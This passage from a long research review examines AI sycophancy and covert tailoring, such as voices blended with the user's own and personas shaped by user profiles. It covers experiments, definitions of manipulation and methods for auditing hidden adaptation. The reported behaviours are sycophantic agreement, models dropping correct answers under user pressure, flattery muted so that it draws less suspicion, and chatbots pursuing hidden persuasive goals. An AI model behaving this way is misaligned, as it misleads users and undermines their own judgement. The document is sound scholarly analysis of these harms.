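In the first study, people answered trivia questions, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they switched to its answer. In the second study, a voice agent gave its opinion on moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant has charged too little. People liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more. The third study used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Over time, people became less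 willing to cooperate with a humanlike agent, while their cooperation with the robotic one held steady.

In the fourth and most realistic experiment, a simulation of a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. The robotic agent's advantage may therefore be weaker when people can see the road for themselves.

Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to *automation bias*, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. A friendly, humanlike persona may weaken that impression and make the agent's answer seem like just another opinion. This explanation fits trivia better than the prisoner's dilemma, where people may have punished the humanlike agent because they took its betrayals personally. Automation bias is also not a sign of good judgement, because people who switch to a robotic agent's answer when it seems objective will also switch when the answer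 is wrong.

These personas were the same for everyone, so the experiments do not test personalization. They do show that an assistant's persona could depend on what the company rewards in training. Rewarding high user ratings would favour a personable assistant, even if people followed its advice less, while rewarding accepted recommendations might favour a robotic one. If the pattern holds for financial advice, Daniel could enjoy talking to the friendly assistant more but be more likely to buy the managed fund from the robotic one.

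## Does tailored presentation make sycophantic answers more harmful?

Most experiments on faces, voices and personas change only how the agent delivers its message, but a product can change the message too. Suppose Daniel wants to put all his retirement savings into shares of the company he works for, and asks his AI assistant whether that is sensible. An assistant prone to content sycophancy may tell him that it is, and may do so in a voice blended with his own.

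Presentation could make that answer more harmful in three ways. Daniel may trust the voice and so act on bad advice he would otherwise have checked. A neutral manner may hide that the assistant is only agreeing with him, whereas constant compliments would have made it obvious. The profile the company uses to tailor the assistant may also change the advice itself.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

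Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that sycophantic answers cause harm, which tailored presentation might increase. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They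 also trusted the model more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

The differences were larger when participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In one such experiment, with 804 people, the gap in how right participants felt was two points. In messages to the other person in the imagined disputes, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

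These figures compare approval with disapproval. The study had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people humbler. The live experiment also had no agreed verdict on who had been at fault, so for some participants the critical model may have been the one that gave the bad answer.

### Trust that carries over to a bad answer

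Let q be the share of an assistant's answers that are wrong because of sycophancy, and f the share of those wrong answers that Daniel acts on. Then q × f is the share of all answers that harm him. Suppose a more sycophantic model raises q from 10% to 20%, and a matched voice raises f from 30% to 40%.

| | Stock voice | Matched voice |
|---|---|---|
| Less sycophantic model | 3% | 4% |
| More sycophantic model | 6% | 8% |

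The matched voice adds one percentage point of harm with the first model and two with the second, although it has the same effect on Daniel in both cases. If matching makes people follow wrong answers at all, it does more harm the more sycophantic the model is.

Cheng and colleagues tested a similar question in their 804-person experiment. They wrote each approving or critical reply in two styles, warm and informal like a close friend's, or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends, and it did not change the effect of sycophancy on either.

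In another experiment, 801 people read the same neutral replies, which the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more, by about one point on an eight-point scale of moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity). But the supposed person's approval influenced their judgement no more than the AI's did, so in this case, at least, the extra trust did not make a bad answer more influential.

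However, sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. The researchers did not randomly assign this perception, and some participants may have called the adviser objective because its reply had already convinced them. If perceived objectivity does strengthen the effect, a matched voice would add to the harm only if it made the assistant seem more impartial. A voice that reminded Daniel of his brother might make it seem less impartial.

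Neither the warm style nor the human label was tailored to the participant, and everything was in text. *Designed to Please* (Feuer, 2026), a student thesis, tested something closer to a tailored voice. In a simulated task, 202 people planned a trip with a voice agent that sounded male or female and was either highly sycophantic or much less so. Sycophancy had no significant effect on any outcome, but both men and women felt more affective trust in an agent of their own gender. Sycophancy may have mattered less here because planning a trip gives an assistant less to validate than a personal conflict does. The thesis measured perceptions of the agent, so it cannot show whether a matched voice made people act on bad suggestions.

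Other experiments also did not compare how often people act on right and wrong advice from matched and unmatched agents. In the trust game with cloned voices, every agent was trustworthy. The study of voice assistants and COVID-19 gave everyone misinformation, so it had no correct answers for comparison. Van Vugt, Bailenson and colleagues gave some unhelpful agents a face like the student's, but their results concern how students felt about the agents.

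Without that comparison, it is unclear whether matching does more harm than good. Suppose the matched voice also makes Daniel act on 70% of good answers instead of 60%. The less sycophantic model gives good answers 90% of the time, so out of every 100 answers, the voice leads him to follow nine more good ones and one more bad one. A company could reasonably defend that, unless a single bad answer can harm Daniel far more than a good one helps him, as it might with his retirement savings. If the voice affects only the bad answers, it has no benefit to offset the harm.

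### Agreement without compliments

An assistant can agree with everything a user says without complimenting them. Sun and Wang tested whether people react differently to this kind of agreement. They had 224 American adults discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. One version then adapted its stance by arguing only for the person's side and playing down the other, while another kept presenting both sides. Each version was either complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral and professional.

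Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Manner | Adapted to the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic (p = .033 for the interaction). The neutral chatbot that adapted was rated highest of the four, although it left out half of the argument.

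Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasing signal without much thought but see two together as a strategy. Some participants' comments fit this. One man whose neutral chatbot agreed with him thought it did because "I was making good points". Among those who got both agreement and compliments, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man".

It matters how Daniel explains the agreement, because the explanation determines how much the agreement tells him. Let p be his initial estimate of the chance that his plan is sound. Let a be how often he thinks the assistant agrees with sound plans, and b how often he thinks it agrees with unsound ones. Once it agrees with him, he should put the chance that his plan is sound at

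p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

Suppose the assistant agrees with 90% of all plans, sound or not, and Daniel starts out 50% confident that his plan is sound. If compliments have tipped him off, he assumes that it agrees with 90% of both sound and unsound plans, and he stays at 50%. If a neutral manner leads him to think that it agrees with 90% of sound plans but only 30% of unsound ones, he moves to 75%. The assistant agrees equally often in both cases, but its agreement makes him more confident only in the second.

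The evidence that people trust neutral agreement more is weaker than the ratings suggest. Sun and Wang inferred the effect from a statistical model in which authenticity raises trust, and the resulting difference in cognitive trust between the neutral and complimentary chatbots was only 0.16 points out of seven. Compliments also raised trust by making the chatbot seem more sociable. Participants barely noticed the difference between the chatbots, rating the complimentary one 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81.

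The experiment does not show that neutral agreement is more persuasive either. On average, participants' attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly. The neutral chatbot that adapted had the highest share of participants who kept or strengthened their existing view, at 73%, compared with 57% for the neutral chatbot that gave both sides. But these figures include people whose views did not change, and the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points.

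Cheng and colleagues' experiment on style supports the finding about trust but not the one about persuasion. Sycophantic replies gained less moral trust when they were warm. If the neutral style was the baseline in the statistical model, as seems likely, sycophancy raised moral trust by about 0.6 points in the neutral style and hardly at all in the warm one. But it influenced people's judgement equally in both styles. A neutral style may therefore help a sycophantic assistant keep people's moral trust without making its replies more persuasive.

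*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that agreement and praise are separate behaviours in language models. If so, a company that responded to complaints about flattery by training its assistant to stop praising users might end up with one that agreed just as often but aroused less suspicion.

People might also be less likely to suspect a voice blended with their own, since they rarely notice their own features in a blend. But Sun and Wang's chatbots did not tailor their manner to each person, so this is only a hypothesis about matched voices.

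### When the user's profile changes the answer

To give Daniel a reserved assistant of about his own age, a company needs a profile of him. If the language model that writes the answers also has access to that profile, it may affect the advice as well as the delivery.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested this on nine models from several companies. They created 500 fictional user profiles, each with a random mix of traits such as age, education, income and personality. Every model answered the same prompts with and without a profile, and was not told how to use it. Another model then compared each pair of replies and chose, for example, the more emotionally validating one. If profiles made no difference, it would choose the personalized reply half the time.

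| Prompt | Quality compared | Personalized reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Request for personal advice | Emotional validation | 66% |
| Request for personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 27% |
| Dispute in which the user was at fault | Emotional validation | 64% |
| Dispute in which the user was at fault | Acceptance of the user's framing | 51% |
| Debate in which the user disagreed | Openness to the user's position | 73% |

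Profiles generally made the models more comforting, but their effect on substance varied. When giving personal advice, models with a profile were more willing to challenge the user's description of the problem. In debates, they conceded more. On factual questions, the profile did not systematically increase sycophancy. Kelley and Riedl attribute the pattern to the model's role. In their view, an adviser can use a profile as a basis for diagnosing the problem, while a peer has a reason to avoid conflict when given one.

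The longer prompt does not explain the debate result. In a check on one model, adding neutral, impersonal text had no effect, but adding only demographic facts did. With those facts added, the judge chose the personalized reply as more open 84% of the time when the user disagreed.

The explanation based on role is less certain. The researchers compared different tasks rather than asking the same question in two roles, so some other difference between the tasks could be responsible. Settling disputes was also an advisory task, but the profile did not affect framing there. Challenging a user's framing is also not always an improvement. Suppose a user whose profile describes them as anxious asks how to deal with an unfair manager. A reply that treats the anxiety as the problem rejects the user's framing, but it may be wrong about the manager.

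Kelley and Riedl also tested longer exchanges, in which one copy of a model defended a position against another copy for ten rounds. In the debates, a profile alone did not make the defender give up its position significantly more often, but it gave up more often when the challenger based its objections on personal experience. The same happened in scenarios where what a user wanted now conflicted with a long-term goal, such as a desire for hard workouts and the goal of avoiding injury. Daniel might argue for his plan this way, by telling the assistant that he has worked at the company for 20 years and seen it survive two recessions. The researchers class the model's role in these scenarios as that of a peer, although the user is asking for advice, so their results do not imply that a financial adviser would stand firm.

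The fictional profiles had no connection to the questions, whereas a real assistant's memory contains what its user has said about the subject. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. User profiles like those an assistant stores in memory were associated with the largest increases in agreement of any context they tested, with a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also reflected a user's own viewpoint more, but only when they could infer it accurately. Some models agreed more even when the context was synthetic, so knowing the user cannot explain all of the increase in agreement.

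The assistant's own persona can also affect its answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe earlier work in which asking a model to play a character changed its behaviour on a range of tasks. They also describe other work in which a model playing someone with an unusual combination of traits and opinions could fall back on stereotypes instead of expressing that person's views. If a company gave Daniel an assistant with the persona of a man his age from his region, the model might also adopt the attitude to risk that it associates with such men.

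### Speaking instead of typing

Speech may make a model more sycophantic before any personalization takes place. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, asked models questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers, for example by suggesting a wrong one. Their main measure is

misleading susceptibility = correct answers changed after the remark / all answers that were correct at first

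They also measured how often models corrected a wrong answer after the user's remark. In one comparison, they gave three models mathematical and moral questions and switched the question, the remark or both from text to speech.

| Question | User's remark | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 14% | 31% |
| Text | Speech | 18% | 24% |
| Speech | Text | 19% | 19% |
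| Speech | Speech | 42% | 23% |

When everything was spoken, the models on average abandoned three times as many correct answers as in text, but the rates varied widely between models. An older open model's rate rose from 35% to 80%, while the rates for versions of Gemini and GPT-4o mini rose from about 4% to between 20% and 24%.

Some of the answers that models changed in speech may come from confusion rather than deference to the user. If speech simply made models more deferential, they should also have accepted more valid corrections, but they corrected fewer wrong answers than they did in text. Yao and colleagues suggest that models may retain a spoken question less reliably than a written one.

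How users spoke had only a small effect on whether models gave in. Models tended to give in slightly more to fast speech than to slow speech, with many exceptions, and background noise made no consistent difference. The experiments did not test whether a model gives in more to some speakers than to others.

Video models can be sycophantic too. *Flattery in Motion* (2025) tested models that answer questions about a video while the user makes misleading suggestions. On its susceptibility scale, where lower is better, the smallest version of one open model scored 45 and the largest scored 15, close to GPT-4o mini's 14. The test varied what the user suggested, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would treat users differently according to their faces.

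### Does the user's voice change the answer?

A speech model could infer Ruth's age, gender or accent from her voice and adjust its advice to match. Recent models seem to do this less than one might expect, partly because they are poor at recognising some of these traits. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 named each speaker's accent correctly in at most one of 15 attempts. A competing model recognised an Indian accent in 13 of 15 attempts but a Mandarin accent in none, and it based its age estimates on the words of the script instead of the voice. Gender is easier to recognise. Qwen3-Omni, the best of three models in *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), identified gender correctly 98% of the time but accent only 25% of the time, where guessing would have scored 17%.

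A model that can recognise a speaker's trait may not use it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models on questions with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical answer. Each model received the question as speech or as a transcript, with or without a written label giving the speaker's age or gender. Hearing an elderly speaker instead of reading the transcript raised the share of stereotypical answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Adding a written label to the same recording raised it by another 20 points.

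Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotypical answer 85% of the time when given the label but only 53% of the time when it had just the voice, even though it correctly classified 88% of elderly speakers when asked. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) also found that models gave male-oriented answers to stereotypical questions even when the speaker was a woman, which makes it doubtful that the speaker's voice caused the bias.

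These tests measure stereotyping rather than sycophancy, and Ambilduke and colleagues used synthetic voices. But written labels also made models yield in Kelley and Riedl's debates. A company could therefore change an assistant's advice without meaning to. For example, separate software might estimate Ruth's age from her speech to choose a voice for her, and store "elderly" in a profile that the language model can read. The model might then give her different financial advice.

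## Should tailored presentation count as sycophancy?

If a stored profile changes what the assistant tells Ruth, the change is visible in the words, and researchers already have names for it. Daniel's blended voice is harder to classify because the words stay the same. Researchers use several definitions of sycophancy, and whether the voice counts depends on which one is applied.

### What the definitions cover

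*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects earlier definitions, including a popular one from Sharma and colleagues that describes sycophancy as a tendency to favor responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition doesn't cover the voice tailored to Daniel, because a timbre is neither true nor false and the software could blend it from a recording of him without knowing his opinions.

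Social sycophancy, as Cheng and colleagues define it, doesn't require a false claim. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model replies that their actions make sense, it contradicts them but still tells them what they hoped to hear. A face that Daniel recognised as his own might similarly affirm his self-image by suggesting that experts look like him. But he hasn't noticed the blend in his assistant's voice, so it can hardly affirm his self-image in this way.

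Definitions based on manner come closer to covering tailored presentation. Sun and Wang's "complimentary demeanour" combines praise with a friendly, conversational style, which might include a warm tone of voice. But a matched voice doesn't have to be warm. Daniel's assistant could read out the terms of the managed fund in a flat, bored version of his own voice.

Ajeya Cotra's informal description from 2021 is the broadest in the collection. It refers to people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" regardless of the long-term consequences. That includes using a voice matched to the user, but it is broad enough to also include a casino handing out free drinks.

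*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer a worse guide to the truth, for example by dropping a caveat. It explicitly does not count a friendly tone or an adapted style as a shift. Daniel's voice seems to meet none of these conditions, since his timbre expresses no belief and the blend does not change the answer.

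Their rule is not easy to apply even to text. Three annotators tried it on 48 items, and their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed least (0.46) on whether the user had expressed anything for the model to shift towards.

Du, Xie and colleagues take a position in between in *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025). They define AI sycophancy as excessive or uncritical alignment with a user's assertions, which again excludes a voice on its own. But they say nonverbal cues amplify sycophancy, because a human flatterer's smiles, nods and tone reinforce the spoken praise. They consider AI sycophancy weaker in this respect because most of it is text, and synthetic voices draw on fixed or learned patterns. That was a reasonable description of most chatbots, but it doesn't fit an assistant that can rebuild its voice from a few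 seconds of the user's speech.

None of the definitions that researchers use to measure sycophancy clearly covers a voice matched to the user when the words stay the same. Anyone who counts this as sycophancy is therefore extending the term and needs to argue for doing so.

### Reasons to include it

People worry about content sycophancy because the model fits its answer to the user, does so to win approval, and leaves the user believing more than the evidence supports. Daniel's voice could share all three features. The software built it from a recording of him, the company or its training process kept it because customers responded well, and its sound gives no evidence about whether a 1.5% fee is worth paying.

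Tailored presentation and sycophantic agreement may have the same cause, since training on users' ratings can favour a likeable voice as well as agreement. If a company penalised only the agreement, training might raise ratings by making the voice more likeable instead, and someone who tested only the words would record less sycophancy.

*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to calling language models sycophantic at all, because a sycophant is a person who fawns on someone important to gain an advantage, and a model has no interests and no idea of advantage. This objection is weaker for a tailored voice than for ordinary chatbot flattery, because a company that tunes a sales agent's voice to each customer does have an interest in making the sale.

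Research on people also supports defining sycophancy broadly. Du and colleagues draw on studies of *ingratiation*, which means trying to become more attractive to someone with power or influence. Ingratiation can be subtle and need not involve lying. A salesman who adopts each customer's accent is ingratiating himself even if everything he says about the product is true.

### Reasons to leave it out

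Opponents of the broad definition can argue that a voice asserts nothing, so it cannot be false, and that sycophancy without any possible error looks like mere charm. Supporters can reply that people mislead one another without asserting anything. A man who walks through a hospital in a borrowed white coat has told no lies, but patients will take his advice for a doctor's. A voice that resembles the listener's can mislead in a somewhat similar way. Among people, the resemblance can be a sign of a shared background, but software can copy the sound without having the background. Opponents can accept all this and still call it deception rather than sycophancy.

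They can also point out that every product has to be presented somehow. A speaking assistant must have a voice, and any stock voice will happen to resemble some customers' voices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice that steer people without forcing them. In its example, Jones is going to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse him for doing it deliberately.

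The example shows that inevitability is no excuse, but not that choosing a pleasant voice is like shoving a rival off a train. Daniel's assistant differs from one with a pleasant stock voice because it would sound different if he were someone else.

Broadening the term "sycophancy" could also make it less useful. Li and colleagues discuss the view that researchers should keep the concept open while the field is young, but respond that this risks diluting it until it explains little. The concept is already loosely defined. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that the boundary between sycophancy and personalization is unclear, and that one team replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper.

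What an experiment shows about sycophancy depends on whether tailored presentation counts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirms people's views with a neutral one, and gives both the same instructions on tone so that only the affirmation differs. If tone were itself sycophancy, the neutral AI could be sycophantic too. The audio test by Yao and colleagues makes models answer in a fixed multiple-choice format, so an assistant could get a perfect score while speaking in a clone of the user's voice.

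*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for treating manner and argument separately. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, before and after a task. For most, the task was a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was told to maintain one side, told to maintain the other, or given no position. A control group just recorded their own views. People moved towards whichever side the model maintained. Nearly all the conversations contained social sycophancy, such as softening a disagreement until it no longer challenged the person. This sycophancy was associated with how people experienced the conversation but not with whether they changed their minds.

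That result is weaker than it sounds. When nearly every conversation is sycophantic, there are few others to compare them with, so an effect on opinion would be hard to detect. The researchers also identified sycophancy from transcripts, not recordings.

The narrow definition is better for measurement. A developer can train a model to correct its users or reset its voice, but neither change fixes the other problem. With a single combined score, the developer couldn't tell which one to fix. This is a reason to measure the two separately, but it doesn't justify ignoring voices in research on approval training.

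### Manipulation and deceptive design

People who apply "sycophancy" only to words need another name for what happens to Daniel, and manipulation is the obvious candidate. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but they usually distinguish it from coercion, which leaves someone no acceptable alternative, and from rational persuasion, which gives them reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence. The target doesn't know how someone is influencing them and couldn't easily find out. Daniel's case fits this definition well. He hears the voice but doesn't know that it is partly his own, and he probably couldn't tell by listening more carefully.

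Critics point out that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are manipulative even though they are obvious. Defenders can reply that these are pressure, which is a different wrong, because someone who recognises a guilt trip can take it into account. Daniel's case does not depend on who is right, because hidden influence could still be wrong even if some manipulation is open.

A more awkward problem is that people often influence each other by non-rational means without doing anything wrong. A candidate who dresses up for an interview reveals little about what they are normally like, but interviewers know that candidates dress up and can allow for it. Hardly anyone expects a financial adviser's voice to be blended with their own, so few customers would know to allow for that.

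Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that gives someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. On this view, the problem is that Daniel trusts the assistant more than its qualities justify. These philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the state of mind as faulty or whether it's enough that it is faulty. Their disagreement matters if the voice drifted towards Daniel's during training, because then nobody at the company had any view of his trust.

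The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defends an account that handles this case more easily. On his account, an influence is manipulative when the influencer did not choose it in order to reveal reasons to the target. Klenk used to call this carelessness, but dropped the word because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan meticulously. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* adds that generative AI raises the risk that people with no bad intentions will manipulate others unwittingly. A voice that training kept because users liked it would count as manipulative, since training would have kept it whether or not it helped anyone see a reason. The difficulty with the account is that it would also count a pleasant stock voice as manipulative, along with much of advertising and product design.

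AI researchers have tried to avoid settling the philosophical question. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four separate questions, about incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Daniel's voice is clearly covert, but the answers to the other three questions are open to dispute. The paper also notes that a system has little incentive to change people if its outputs barely affect them. If matched voices turn out not to influence users, training would not favor them.

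In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define manipulation without requiring intent. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. They wrote this for text but expected parts of their analysis to extend to voice. Because the definition concerns likely effects, experiments can test whether an output meets it. For a matched voice, the most doubtful condition is the first, that it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behavior, because results on trust and compliance are mixed.

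Calling a feature *deceptive design*, or a dark pattern, blames the designer, because the term covers interface features deliberately built to mislead or pressure users into actions that mainly serve the designer. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to synthetic Mandarin speech. With an authoritative-sounding voice, the share of choices that went to the promoted option rose from 22.7% to 77.3% in a question-answering task, where that option was false, and from 2.9% to 61.7% in a shopping task. Participants often did not notice the voice's influence.

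The study had only 36 participants, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. It did not match the voices to anyone, and it suggests that tailoring may not be the most powerful way for a company to use a voice. The label "deceptive design" fits a company that blends voices on purpose, but not one whose training produced the blend by accident.

### A test with four parts

The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethics often doesn't need an agreed definition of manipulation. It is more useful to identify the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. For tailored presentation, the arguments point to four such features. Presentation does the same work as sycophancy if

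1. it depends on who the user is,
2. it carries no information about the quality of the advice,
3. it makes the user more likely to accept the advice, and
4. the user would not endorse it after learning what it does and why.

The test covers only presentation that depends on the user, which answers the objection that every product has some presentation. If Ruth and Daniel make the same request and hear the same voice, the test does not apply, however charming the voice is. A stock voice can still be manipulative, as the authoritative Mandarin one may have been, but it isn't adapting to please a particular user.

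The requirement about information means we don't have to decide whether a voice can be false. A blended voice accompanies all the advice, sound or not, so it should not change Daniel's mind, just as agreement from an assistant that agrees with every plan should not. A voice that hesitates when the model's confidence is low also changes how much he believes, but it gives him a good reason. If it hesitates over 10% of sound answers and 40% of unsound ones, and Daniel starts out 50% confident that an answer is sound, a hesitation should lower his confidence to 20%.

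Acceptance has to be measured against an alternative, such as the stock voice. This requirement excludes features that make an assistant more pleasant without changing users' decisions.

The last part concerns endorsement rather than secrecy, because people would welcome many adjustments they are never told about, such as a louder voice in a noisy kitchen. The disclosure has to be specific. Daniel would need to hear something like "This voice is partly yours, because customers buy more from voices like their own."

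Unlike the usual definitions of sycophancy, the test does not require bad advice, so a blended voice that recommended only cheap index funds could still count as sycophantic. Some people will see that as a flaw, but the same issue arises in the philosophical debate about nudges, and few philosophers think a good outcome settles whether someone was manipulated. Many hold that manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the wrong. On that view, a voice could meet all four conditions and still be justified on balance.

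### Five cases

| Case | Depends on the user? | Uninformative about quality? | Raises acceptance? | Would the user object? | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent chosen for intelligibility | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, through better understanding | Unlikely | No |
| Voice the user picked | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Usually not | Usually not |
| Health adviser of the patient's ethnicity | Yes | Disputed | Perhaps | Some would | Unclear |
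| Covert sales agent that resembles the user | Yes | Yes | Not established | Probably | Yes, if it works |
| Companion tuned for time spent | Yes | Yes | Raises time spent | Depends when one asks | Unclear |

Suppose Ruth keeps asking an assistant with a strong Glasgow accent to repeat itself, and the software switches to an American one. She may follow more of its advice because she can understand it, and she would probably be grateful if she learned of the switch. It would be different if the company tried several accents on her and kept the one that got her to buy the most. Quizzing users on what the advice said could help show which the company was doing. An accent that makes speech clearer should improve their answers and help them reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. Greater clarity would not explain why a British accent made wrong answers more credible to American students.

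When Daniel picks a voice from a menu, he endorses how it sounds, but not necessarily how it affects him. If the menu added that customers who choose this voice check the fees half as often, he might keep it anyway, or he might go back to the stock voice for financial advice and use this one only for recipes. The result of the test depends on how much the company discloses, and companies will often not know the effects of their own voices well enough to disclose them.

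The health adviser is a harder case. Suppose a hospital's app shows a Black patient with high blood pressure a Black doctor's face. A human doctor who shares the patient's background may know, for example, what the patient's family eats or how other clinics have treated them. If the app only puts a different face on the same model, that knowledge is missing, and the face is as misleading as a borrowed white coat. If the hospital has also adapted the dietary advice and tested it with Black patients, the face is a fairly honest sign of the advice the patient will get.

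Patients would also disagree about whether they endorsed the match. One might find it reassuring, while another might resent an app that guessed their ethnicity and assumed they would want a doctor who shared it. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* considers a mental health assistant that influences patients by appealing to social stereotypes. This is neither persuasion nor coercion, but it isn't necessarily manipulation either, since many kinds of influence are none of the three. If a matched face led more patients to take medicine they needed, that benefit could justify the match. The endorsement test doesn't account for this benefit, or determine whose endorsement should count when a hospital must choose one policy for everyone.

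Daniel's sales agent fits the test best. The voice depends on him and accompanies good and bad recommendations alike. Voters reacted badly when they learned that a candidate's picture contained their own face, so Daniel might object too. But it is doubtful whether the voice makes him more likely to buy. If it doesn't, it passes the test even if the company blended the voices to get round his judgement, which seems too generous. The test could instead depend on whether the company chose the voice to raise acceptance, but that would miss a voice that drifted towards Daniel's during training without anyone intending it. Counting a feature if it either raises acceptance or was meant to would cover both cases, though it would sometimes condemn a design that affects nobody.

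A companion chatbot often gives no advice, so "acceptance" has to mean something like the user staying for another half hour. Du and colleagues describe how an app such as Replika might bring up a stressful meeting the user mentioned a week earlier. They expect such personalized validation to increase emotional dependency, but offer this as a proposition for others to test.

Suppose Grace talks to a companion app for two hours every evening. Over six months, its persona has taken on her late husband's dry humour because that kept her talking. If someone explains this to her, she may say she wants it to stay as it is. That could be her considered judgement or a result of the attachment the persona produced. She might have found the idea repellent before she first used the app, but she didn't yet know what the companionship would mean to her. The test is whether she would endorse the persona,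 which leaves open whether to use her judgement from before or after she started using the app.

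## How could hidden adaptation be audited?

Grace can endorse or reject her companion's dry humour only if someone finds out that it developed to keep her talking, and Daniel can object to his assistant's voice only if someone finds out that it is blended. An auditor would have to find out whether the assistant changes its presentation to suit each user, and then whether those changes affect what users do.

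These are separate questions because a system can try to influence people without succeeding. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had people discuss public policy with a text chatbot that had a hidden goal. When the researchers told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, 30.3% of its replies contained them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or acted on them. Similarly, an assistant might match every customer's voice without gaining anything.

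### Identical requests in different voices

An auditor can test whether an assistant adapts by creating matched test users who differ only in their voices or faces. Each has a new account with the same settings and asks the same questions, such as where to put $20,000 of retirement savings. Voice-cloning software can read the same script in each test user's voice. If the assistant uses a camera, video software can put different faces on the same head movements. The auditor then records the voice or face the assistant presents to each test user.

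*The Voice Behind the Words* used the first half of this design. The researchers cloned the voices of 12 speakers, a man and a woman for each of six English accents, and had each clone ask the same 40 questions with and without hesitations. Three models produced 2,880 replies in total. Two of the models transcribed all the accents about equally well, so mishearing is unlikely to explain any differences in their answers. But the researchers scored only the words of the replies, not the voices that spoke them. They also had only one speaker for each combination of accent and gender, so they couldn't separate the effect of an accent from that of one person's voice. An audit of voice matching would need many speakers in each group.

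Researchers already audit social media with artificial accounts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model operated each account as one of 14 personas, with 80 accounts per persona. Some accounts with the same persona gave X a different age, gender or location but behaved the same way. If X then showed them different posts, the cause was the profile rather than what the account had clicked on.

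On average, changing these details made little difference. But the effects varied between personas and sometimes went in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out. Similarly, an assistant might match only older customers' voices, and an audit that reported only an average could miss it.

Artificial accounts have to look real. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers routed their accounts through residential US internet addresses, matched the language and time zone to each address, and checked that nothing leaked their true location. A voice audit would also have to evade any synthetic-speech detection, since a company might treat a caller it suspects of fraud differently from a customer.

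The auditor should also test the app that customers use, because a model may behave differently there than through an API, a connection for other software. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two routes for four models and found that social sycophancy differed between them. Developers can reach most models through an API, and it is easier to automate, but it might leave out the part of a product that chooses the voice.

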